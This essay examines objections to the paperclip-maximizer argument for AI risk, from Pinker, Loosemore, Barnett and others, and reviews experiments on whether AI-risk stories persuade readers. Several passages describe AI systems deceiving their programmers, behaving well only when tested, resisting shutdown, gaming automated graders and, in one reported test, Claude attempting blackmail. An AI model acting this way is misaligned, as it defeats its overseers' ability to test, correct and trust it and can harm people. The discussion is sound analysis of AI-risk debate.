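Chiang, Stross and Carr kept the paperclip maximizer but gave it a new meaning. Other critics have rejected it outright. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most AI doomsday scenarios preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies as raw materials".

A critic who shows that the paperclip story is absurd may have refuted only the story. The warning behind it rests on claims about goals, training and power, which could be true even if nobody ever builds a machine to make paperclips. But some objections challenge those claims directly, and advocates who answer every critic with "it's only an illustration" can miss those objections.

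### Too clever to misread a request

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the best-known objection in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Popular Science also published the passage, as *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker grouped the genie, King Midas and the paperclips as stories in which people give an AI a goal and it carries out the goal literally, however much that harms them. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean.

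Pinker argued that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He wrote that a robot told to "Grab the waiter" lifts the man over its head only in a television comedy. In another piece, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he said that a system devoted to paperclips and oblivious to everything else would be "artificially stupid".

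This is a good objection to the story as many people tell it. Chen's article blamed a lack of common sense, and Business Insider suggested that the machine might not realize it was doing harm. If the disaster depends on a misunderstanding, critics can fairly ask how the machine came to understand everything else.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the standard reply in the title of a 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Suppose a machine ranks plans only by how many paperclips they produce. One plan yields 1,000 paperclips and delights the owner, and another yields a million and horrifies him. The machine understands what the owner wants and predicts both reactions correctly, but it picks the second plan because that plan produces more paperclips. Its knowledge of the owner affects its plans only if he might interfere, and then it makes the machine more dangerous, because a machine that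 can predict people can also deceive them. To get the first plan, the designers would have to make the owner's wishes count in the ranking.

Bensinger added that a superintelligence could probably tell its designers what they should have programmed it to care about, but by then it would already be running on what they did program. A critic in the comments argued that such a capable machine would very likely understand what it was meant to do. The reply was that "meant" is ambiguous, because what the programmers want, what they wrote down as the design objective and what the code does can differ, and the machine acts on the code.

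Pinker's own chapter supports this reply. A few paragraphs before he discusses the paperclips, he dismisses the fear of a robot uprising on the ground that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He uses this separation to rule out a machine that craves power, but then relies on intelligence to guarantee that the machine wants what we meant. If intelligence and goals are separate, skill at balancing conflicting goals will protect us only if the machine's goals include ours.

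Pinker also leaves out instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an AI craving power. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, many of them admirers of his books, were surprised that he had argued about AI danger for years without showing any familiarity with the idea.

Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, makes a simpler version of the objection in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value our existence. Müller and Cannon reached the same conclusion, but Franzen doesn't give their argument for it, and Häggström's reply applies to his version too. Franzen adds that if he is wrong, we could fight back with other powerful AIs that are on our side. But that assumes developers will know how to put an AI on our side, which the people he disagrees with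 doubt.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher then at Wells College in New York State, made a more careful case in a 2014 conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The paper examines a machine that is supposed to be benevolent. Its programmers tell it to make people happy, and it connects everybody to a drip that floods their brains with pleasure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had described this scenario in 2012 and compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice.

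The machine in this story knows that people are begging it to stop, that its programmers had ordinary happiness in mind, and that the drip results from a programming error. It goes ahead anyway, as though its reasoning could not be wrong. Loosemore named this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In the version of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that he posted on LessWrong in 2015, he concluded that such a machine is too incoherent to be plausible. If anybody did build one, he expected it to notice the fault and modify itself, probably becoming safer.

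Readers replied to Loosemore at length in the comments on *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. One said Yudkowsky had never imagined an infallible machine. The machine he imagined would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but "It just won't care". Another reader thought Loosemore had confused beliefs with goals. If the machine's goal is to make every brain resemble a sample of happy brains, it can doubt any of its beliefs about brains, but an argument about true happiness or human rights has no bearing on whether the brains match. A third compared the AI to a machine with a bug in its built-in arithmetic, which checks its sums with the same faulty arithmetic and gets the same wrong answers.

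These replies refute the charge of incoherence. A machine can believe that its designers wanted something else and still act on its goal without contradiction. People who use birth control do much the same, since knowing what natural selection favoured gives them no reason to want more children.

Loosemore makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone would isolate a machine's goal from everything it learns. He preferred a design in which a concept such as friendliness consists of many weak constraints that adjust to one another, so that no single rule can override the rest. He thought such a system would automatically count psychological manipulation as forcing people, because manipulation involves deception, which is linked to harm. He also proposed that the machine check any plan that imposes something on people by first asking a sample of them.

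A commenter doubted that this would be as easy as it sounds, because the machine's concept of giving people a choice might match ours in all the familiar examples but differ in an important unfamiliar one. Loosemore kept most of his design private because he believed that the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it very powerful, so he could not settle the matter by showing it.

Another commenter, who worked on numerical optimization, told a story about the mathematician George Dantzig, who tried to compute an ideal weight-loss diet. The program's solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. His wife Anne could laugh that off because she read the plan before anyone acted on it. The commenter worried, as Wiener had, about computers that carry out their plans before anyone has time to read them.

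The vinegar example shows that a competent person can misstate a problem and get a perfect solution to the misstated version. Pinker could fairly answer that a diet program isn't intelligent and doesn't understand what a diet is for. But when he and Loosemore were writing, no program understood much about the purpose of any request.

### Chatbots that know what you mean

Critics can now say that the literal-minded machine is out of date, because chatbots built on language models correctly interpret phrases like "kill the light".

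Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, worked out the most careful version in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. His claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* is about how hard it is to *specify* human values, meaning to put them in a form that engineers can use. He notes at the start that he is not saying MIRI expected AIs to be unable to understand those values.

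Yudkowsky had illustrated that difficulty in 2007 with *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until the outcome its user has described comes about. The user wants to save his elderly mother, who is trapped in a burning building. The device has a Regret Button for emergencies, and it steers away from any future in which somebody presses the button. When the user begins to reach for it, a burning beam falls and crushes him. Because he never pressed the button, the outcome was excellent by the device's measure. To make a wish safe, he would have to include nearly everything he cares about.

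Barnett argues that GPT-4 can do much of this. Given a description of the falling beam, it will identify that as something the user would not have wanted, and its judgments of most everyday outcomes are about as sensible as a person's. Training a program on human writing has therefore already produced, as a by-product, a usable if approximate statement of human values. If he is right, Bensinger's point about timing also loses some force, because designers can learn what they should have written from a much weaker system that poses little danger, without waiting for a superintelligence.

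Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Barnett had missed a step. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, and that getting it into the machine's knowledge is a different and much easier task. Barnett had opened with the caveat because he expected this answer. He accepted the distinction between knowledge and preferences but still thought one part of the old problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI used to suggest. He seems to be right on that narrow point. At least one participant in the discussion wrote that the field in general had changed its mind about this since 2007.

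A better reply is that a powerful system can find the rare errors in an approximate statement of our values. Suppose a language model grades plans and mistakenly gives top marks to one terrible plan in a million. A planner that considers ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of coming across such a plan. A planner that considers a billion will come across about a thousand, and if they score higher than every sound plan, it will choose one. The result can be as bad as with a genie that takes wishes literally, even though the grader understands English very well. A chatbot answering a question doesn't search nearly that hard, but developers do something similar in training when they reward a system, over millions of attempts, for pleasing an automated judge.

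A stronger form of the objection is that language models can identify what people intend and usually do it. Anyone who says that the genie knows but doesn't care now has to explain why these models behave so much as if they did care. Bensinger's reply also assumed that engineers would write the machine's goal by hand, and nobody writes a language model's goal that way.

Advocates can answer by pointing to inner misalignment. During training, a system that has learned to be helpful may behave just like one that has learned that helpfulness is rewarded. Much of the later debate is about which of these to expect as systems become more capable. Some people think training mainly instils habits, so that an agent asked to write some software would never consider seizing other people's computers to do it. Others expect capable agents to look for any means that will reach a target, and to reject the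 seizure only if training has made them care about the owners. The three stories don't help anyone choose between these predictions, and recorded cases of AI misbehaviour are much more direct evidence.

Barnett has since become more impatient. He and two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize complained in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that their critics had "no standard argument to respond to". MIRI had in fact published a candidate a few months earlier. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, reduce the case to five claims:

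1. AI progress will not stop at human-level abilities.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.
4. Building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can still avert the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response.

Chatbots' success at understanding people doesn't refute any claim on this list, because none of the claims requires a machine to misunderstand anyone. Chatbots' good behaviour is some evidence against the third claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on the dispute about habits and targets. Barnett and his colleagues are right that MIRI doesn't speak for everybody who worries about AI. A critic who answers one version of the argument may well learn afterwards that the real argument is different.

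Of the three stories, the language-model objection applies most strongly to Midas, because his story is entirely about the wording of a wish. It applies even more strongly to the recent retelling in which a user types a careless prompt, because chatbots are especially good at handling those.

### "Don't build one"

In the same chapter, Pinker imagined a Doomsday Computer that was malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof, and answered, "Don't build one." He likewise thinks no technologically sophisticated society would ever invent a paperclip machine and put it in charge. A forum member commenting on *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* agreed, writing that the scenario is coherent if such an AI is created, "but none will be".

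Defenders usually reply that paperclips stand for any goal. This is enough for somebody who has read Bostrom's paper on orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

Most people have heard only the story. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) says in its summary that an AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy us and that some "might just want to make office equipment". Skeptic likewise describes a machine "designed to make paperclips". Readers can learn from either that an AI can be dangerous without malice, which is part of the argument. But both say the machine was "designed" to make paperclips, and a sensible reader will conclude, with Pinker, that nobody should build such a machine.

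A reader of the popular paperclip story would have to make two generalizations to reach the warning. The first is that the content of the goal makes little difference, which is a little easier to infer because paperclips are so harmless. The second is that the machine might end up with a goal that nobody chose. Nothing in the popular story hints at this, and the word "designed" suggests the opposite. Without the second generalization, the reader will suppose that the remedy is to choose a more sensible goal.

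Replacing the paperclips with something useful solves only part of the problem. In one of Pinker's own examples, an AI floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at a set level. People would certainly build a machine to control a dam, so the objection that "nobody would build it" fails, but a critic can still say that the engineers would notice the town. Another commenter in the paperclips discussion thought developers were more likely to train an AI to maximize happiness, but a listener can respond by suggesting a better definition of happiness. Objections of this kind lose their force only when the story is about training, because developers who are trying to build a helpful assistant never decide to build the dangerous machine.

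Another commenter made the objection without relying on the silliness of the goal. A paperclip maximizer has no primary goal of avoiding harm, obeying people or shutting down on request, so its designers have in effect left out the off switch. The commenter wrote that this is true "for any value of 'paperclip'", which makes the objection better than Pinker's because it applies to every machine with a single overriding goal. It also shows what developers could add, though Soares's work on the broom suggests that adding it is harder than it looks.

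Pinker is also confident because, he says, engineers develop AI step by step and test it before they rely on it. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker had also put Russell on a list of experts who dismiss the threat. The writer Émile Torres objected that Russell does worry about badly designed systems, and Pinker defended the list in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019). Given how Russell used the Midas story, his remark about bridges makes more sense as a standard for AI research than as a claim that the field already meets it.

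The comparison with bridges is also weak because a bridge doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected. According to an exchange published by Econlib (2016), a capable paperclip maximizer would persuade its programmers that it was friendly, conceal its real thoughts and give no sign of its true goal until it was almost certain to succeed. If so, a machine could pass every test and still be dangerous. Retellings of the paperclip story seldom include this deception, so readers who know only the story have no answer to "they would test it first".

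If we should expect both safe and dangerous machines to behave well in tests, as this answer implies, then good behaviour is hardly evidence for either side. Sceptics will therefore complain that the theory is unfalsifiable, as Barnett and his colleagues do in their title. Advocates can answer this complaint only by naming evidence that would change their minds, such as what researchers find when they look inside models or test models that don't detect that they are being watched.

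### Science fiction and our own fears

Some critics ask why people tell these stories and don't dispute the stories themselves. The computer scientist Erik J. Larson does this in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). In his view, thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears.

Larson compares the stories with famous thought experiments in philosophy and science. In 1714 Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. Larson observes that philosophers of mind use thought experiments so often partly because their central problem is so hard to settle by observation.

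The mill supports his suspicion. Leibniz's visitor looks at the machinery and feels there could be no mind in it, but a materialist who doesn't share the feeling can reject the conclusion. The paperclip maximizer depends less on this kind of intuition, because a reader can check whether its behaviour follows from its goal and its ability to plan without deciding whether it is conscious. Intuition matters more to the story's other assumptions, especially that the machine could overpower everyone and that the machines we build will resemble it. Readers who grew up on films about robot uprisings may accept the first assumption too easily.

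Larson's scientific example is more encouraging for Bostrom. At sixteen, Einstein wondered what he would see if he could run alongside a beam of light, and the question gradually led him to special relativity. The daydream was valuable because the resulting theory had consequences that physicists could test. The paperclip maximizer has no testable consequences by itself, because nobody is going to build one to find out what happens. But instrumental convergence implies that capable agents with ordinary goals will sometimes resist being switched off, and researchers can look for that.

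Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, was blunter. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in September 2026, he said that doomsday arguments "don't really hold water", that they were "sci-fi", and that they appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He added that the leading AI companies found them tempting because they helped with recruitment. He was speaking about doomsday arguments in general, and the paperclips were one of the examples in the report.

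Only the first of these remarks is about whether the arguments are sound, and the report gives no reason for it. The others are about the people who believe the arguments. Childish people can believe true things, and a company can use a true warning to recruit. His remark about recruitment still matters, because if companies benefit from a frightening story, we should give less weight to their executives repeating it.

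The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed. This is wrong as an account of where the story began, since Wiener was comparing machines to the sorcerer's apprentice in 1960, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about paperclips years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Ball's claim is more plausible if it is about who has made the story so prominent lately.

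In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the computer that takes over the world a staple of science fiction, but said that so many people believed in it that one had to take them seriously. He set out the premises of Bostrom's argument, then criticized it.

Cegłowski opened with a scenario from 1945 that sounds even more like science fiction. As physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and the worry was that the reaction would sustain itself and spread. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

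They would have been reckless to dismiss the question because it sounded far-fetched. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so people who warn about it can't calculate how likely a catastrophe is, nor can critics who call it science fiction demonstrate a margin of safety.

### The example and the argument

A critic can rebut an example by showing that the case could not happen or that nobody would let it happen, but rebutting an argument requires showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. When the example is invented, rather than a real case such as a missing child, people can also disagree about which premises it was meant to support.

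A reader of Loosemore's essay told him that the scenarios he attacked were "merely illustrative". The reader said that designers could probably guard against any particular failure, but there would be many others, and nobody could foresee them all by thinking up exotic disasters. Loosemore had complained of a bait-and-switch. The reader's point is legitimate, since a safety engineer who describes one way a plant might explode doesn't mean it is the only way. But Loosemore's complaint is partly fair too. An advocate who gives up each example once a critic refutes it needs separate evidence that the other failures exist, and can't keep using the refuted example for its emotional effect.

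Pinker attacks the argument as well as the stories. He thinks of intelligence as a collection of gadgets for different problems, and denies that it is a single power that can grow without limit. He also points out that knowledge comes from observation and experiment, which take time however fast one thinks. He borrows the computer scientist Ramez Naam's example of a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a better microprocessor but then has to wait for somebody to build the factory. If these points hold, the machine might not be able to overpower humanity, and the argument fails whatever the machine's goal is.

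Scott Alexander replied to the first of them in October 2026 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Alexander (2026) says he needs no grand theory of intelligence, only the observation that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 and that later models will be smarter still. In 2022 he and Pinker debated whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Alexander said they would, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander adds that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, which is hard to explain if intelligence is only a collection of separate gadgets.

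Alexander wins this exchange. Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build a general AI and that the slightest change in the scoring rules would confuse a game-playing program, and both statements are badly out of date. Naam's point about the factory holds up better, because a machine that thinks quickly must still wait for construction and experiments. But Alexander's evidence only makes the machine's power more believable, and doesn't show what goals the machine would have.

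Pinker also complains that the argument is too long. In remarks in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who worry about AI of starting with a couple of assumptions and "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a sound warning about probabilities. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, all five hold only about 33% of the time. The problem is easy to miss in the paperclip story, because a listener who is following a plot doesn't stop to multiply. Yet a one-in-three chance of extinction would be appalling, and the figure would be higher if there were several routes to the same disaster. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three, so a critic has to show that at least one assumption is very unlikely, not just that there are many of them.

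In November 2026 Pinker replied to Alexander at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The reply leaves the paperclips aside and begins with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons. The scenario doesn't involve a silly order or a misunderstanding of what anyone meant.

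Alexander still faced ridicule for the more realistic scenario. Pinker headed his first section "Really? Really?" and pointed out that 2027, the year the authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that their median estimates were somewhat later. A detailed forecast avoids the absurdity of the paperclips, but it gives critics dates and details to attack. When the year passes quietly, many readers will think the argument was wrong as well as the date.

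Pinker's opponents often say that he hasn't understood them. *A detailed critique of one section*, a long LessWrong post about his chapter, accuses the chapter of misrepresenting ideas and ignoring contradictory evidence. But some opponents admit they share the blame. One commenter on his debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that Pinker might never have read about instrumental convergence, and asked what good, widely shared introductions to it existed. The commenter could think of Robert Miles's videos, which "you could easily miss", while the paperclip story is much better known.

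The commenter who said that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer drew the same lesson, that people may rightly reject the scenario and then conclude that AI risk in general is nothing to worry about. The commenter wrote that it is "a problem" if the field's standard thought experiment is so easy to dismiss. Other advocates defend the absurdity on the grounds that a goal nobody cares about carries no emotional weight. This defence works for readers who are willing to ask what the absurdity is for, but hostile or hurried readers can dismiss the scenario as absurd without asking.

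The argument can also be hard to assess when it is stated without a story. In the Econlib exchange, a sceptic who was given the premises one by one agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements under that heading "sufficiently jargony" that he couldn't tell whether he agreed with them.

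## Do experiments show that such stories persuade people?

Advocates hope that the paperclip story makes the argument about AI easier to understand, and some of them worry that it also makes the argument easier to mock. An experiment could test for both effects. None of the studies described here compared the paperclip maximizer with a myth, a real case and a plain argument, though a little-known study may have done so. Researchers have tested essays, short arguments, news articles and slogans about AI risk, and at least one of the essays contained the paperclip story.

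A story can persuade people in some ways but not others. People may understand the argument and reject it, feel frightened by a story they have misunderstood, or worry a great deal without wanting the government to act. Most of the studies measured worry, a few measured support for action, and hardly any checked whether people had understood the argument.

### What a direct test would look like

Researchers could begin with a single statement of the argument, such as the five steps that lead from a machine's worthless goal to the end of humanity. One group would read it without an example. Other groups would read it with the paperclip maximizer, with Midas or the apprentice, or with a recorded case of an AI system doing something its developers didn't want. All the versions should be equally long, so the one without an example would explain the steps in more detail. Researchers would assign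 people to versions at random. It would also help to have several writers tell each story, so that the results depend less on how well any one version is written.

To measure understanding, the researchers could ask questions that people who misread the stories in common ways would get wrong, such as whether the machine misunderstands what its makers wanted and whether giving it a more useful goal would remove the danger. A reader who answers yes to both has learned the wrong lesson, no matter how worried he or she is.

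Concern is easier to measure than support or ridicule, because researchers can ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is before and after they read the story. To measure support, offering people a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition, is more informative than asking their views on regulation, since people can say they favour it without doing anything about it. To measure ridicule, researchers could ask people how credible the author seems, then have them explain the argument to a friend and count how many make fun of it.

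The test would need many participants. Suppose the paperclip story changed average concern by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 6,400 people for four groups. If the effect were twice as large, 400 per group would be enough.

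### Two experiments that came close

In September 2016 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to help him find out whether persuasive essays work. In the call for volunteers, *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he said they would read an essay about AI risk and answer questions, and could stop reading whenever they lost interest.

Each reader got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth, which is close to random assignment. Four of the essays were introductions to AI risk: Urban's from Wait But Why, a draft by Alexander, and one each by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, a placebo, was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and about two-thirds of readers had no idea who had written their essay.

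About three thousand people took part, and 70% said they had finished reading. Alexander's main question, chosen in advance, was how concerned they were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern rose by about half a point on average. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the differences among the four were too small to distinguish from chance. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

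Cantor's essay contained the paperclip story, which Cantor called a parable. The essay did about as well as the others on the day people read it, but over the following month its readers lost more of the concern they had gained than the other groups did. If the parable had made the argument more memorable, we would expect the opposite. Alexander attributed the drop to noise. The essay also differed from the others in ways unrelated to the story. By Cantor's estimate it was a fifth of their length, and several readers complained about its academic style.

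One of those readers said she gave up when Cantor, after telling the parable, granted that it might seem silly and supposed that the reader was thinking a clever machine would realize paperclips were a waste of resources. "I'm not five years old; of course I don't think that," she wrote. She had grown up on science fiction and took it for granted that an alien mind would not think like a human one. Cantor replied that the essay was written on the assumption that most readers would raise that objection, and conceded that this might have put some of them off. A passage that answers one reader's objection can therefore insult another who never had it, and an average for the whole group would not show either reaction.

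Alexander's volunteers were also unusually familiar with the debate over AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% said they knew it fairly well. The thousand or so who knew only a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which Alexander didn't consider very different from the average. A commenter suspected that some people had raised their scores out of politeness, because they liked Alexander and could tell the essay was meant to persuade them. Alexander thought this was less of a problem than it seemed, because he kept getting messages from people in the placebo group who couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI.

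The other close test is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field surveyed 111 experts with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and randomly gave each person one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from *Of myths and moonshine*, the comment in which Russell drew a moral from the genie, the apprentice and Midas. It is unclear whether the excerpt included that passage. The other readings were Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

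Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and which text they had read made little difference. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. So an expert can rate a text highly without changing their mind, and researchers who ask only whether a message is convincing may overestimate its effect on readers' views.

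Only 87 of the experts reached the final questions, about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, the survey could reliably detect a difference between two groups' final answers only if it was about a full point or more on the five-point scale. Alexander found a shift of half a point on a ten-point scale with thousands of readers. Field's result rules out a dramatic effect on experts but provides almost no evidence about whether there is an effect as small as the one Alexander found.

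### Arguments without a story

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tested an argument very close to that of the paperclip story, but without the story. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* opens with this argument, which is about "competent non-aligned agents". According to the argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be capable enough to achieve their goals, so they will end up controlling the future.

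In the main round of the experiment, 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity. They then read one argument and estimated the chance again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

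Some of those changes were accidental. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The researchers also included a control paragraph. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. A high rating for the paperclip story therefore would not show that anyone had followed its reasoning.

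In an earlier round, the researchers had listed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the average estimate went up. The numbers are small, but they matter for stories as well known as the paperclip maximizer, because many people now hear it together with a rebuttal such as Pinker's. A test that presents the story alone might show that it persuades people even if it has the opposite effect in public debate.

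The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, for instance through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about hostile or indifferent new agents ranked lower. This would favor writers such as Chiang and Stross, who use the paperclips to talk about companies. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking could easily change if someone repeated the test. The argument from expert opinion ranked last. Its text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and a commenter on AI Impacts plausibly suggested that people who had started with a higher figure may have moved down toward it.

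A longer and more alarming text had a clearer effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a program "thinks", affects how people see it. They gave 718 Americans explanatory articles with or without such language and found little or no difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another 97 people a packet labelled "Doomsday". It contained an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an account of a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

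People who read the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive. The results fitted a real change about 147,000 times better than no change, a ratio known as a *Bayes factor*. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about people losing control of AI, although this was the question closest to the argument in all three stock illustrations and two of the three articles dealt with it directly. So reading such articles can give people a much worse opinion of AI without clearly persuading them that it might escape human control.

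There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The researchers compared each reader's answers before and after reading, but did not compare the Doomsday group with people who had read something else. To avoid repetition, they also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control the second time, so part of any change could come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is firmer because that question stayed the same.

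Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot. Participants used more human terms for the chatbot after reading the Doomsday packet than before. Bostrom chose paperclips partly to stop readers from imagining humanlike motives. An experiment could directly test whether his example does this better than real reports do. The blackmail story seems especially likely to make people think of a human villain.

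### Does a vivid story cost credibility?

Research on persuasion gives some reason to expect stories to work, because people often respond more strongly to one suffering person than to a large number. Tabi Ward tested this effect on AI risks in an honours thesis, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Ward and colleagues wrote short texts about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each text had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics, and each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one.

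Every kind of text increased concern, and the ones with an individual victim increased it very slightly more, by 0.06 points on the researchers' scale. People also found the stories about individuals more vivid, and the difference in concern largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. This suggests that vividness caused the difference, but the researchers did not vary vividness on its own, so the cause could be something else that goes with it.

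The most compelling text was a hypothetical story about someone poisoned with a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Most of the others came from news reports, so an invented case can evidently be as compelling as real ones if readers can picture the victim.

By this standard the paperclip maximizer is a weak story, because it kills everybody but names no victims. The older tales do better, particularly Hawthorne's version of Midas, in which the king's daughter turns to gold, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which the Whites' son dies. Ward and colleagues suggested that readers would also find it hard to be frightened by a thought experiment about an AI asked to copy a strawberry cell by cell. They based this prediction on their results but didn't test it.

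In 2016, however, Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and Owen Cotton-Barratt surveyed strategies for explaining AI risk to general audiences and advised speakers to avoid "overly vivid or grave disaster scenarios". They also advised leaving out science fiction unless speakers expect the gain in interest to outweigh the loss of credibility. Their other four recommendations were to let the audience think through the effects of human-level AI for themselves, mention credible people who are worried, compare AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear energy, and not rely entirely on abstractions. Yampolskiy (2021) reprints all six in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

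Yampolskiy gives no sample size or design for the survey, so it is hard to know how much weight the advice deserves. He does say that most of the strategies worked and none backfired. The advice about science fiction is compatible with Ward's finding, because Ward measured concern and the advice is about how people judge the field and its researchers. The same story could raise a listener's concern and lower their opinion of the speaker. "Vivid" can also mean either easy to picture or extreme. A story about one poisoned man is easy to picture, whereas the end of the world is extreme but hard to picture. The paperclip story is extreme but not very easy to picture, which may be the worst combination.

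Such stories seem to put off experts more easily than the public. According to Field, Vael Gates interviewed about a hundred AI researchers in 2022 and found that they preferred texts written for people in their own field, usually by other machine learning researchers. Those texts tend to be more technical and less philosophical. Engineers who usually start from the faults of existing systems have little use for a thought experiment about a machine that nobody can build.

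Some of the experts in Field's own survey had a similar reaction. When Field asked what was implausible about the reading, one wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to a text that extended a trend line into the future. Both complaints were presumably about Aschenbrenner's scenario, so a forecast can evidently provoke the same impatience as a story about paperclips.

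### From worry to action

A frightening story about AI may not get people to act, which is what campaigners want. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make the public care about AI's risks, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work.

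The October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Because people had to choose, they couldn't give every message a high score.

Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages that told a story did not always do well. In one message about mental health, the speaker said that AI "was a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. That message did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme.

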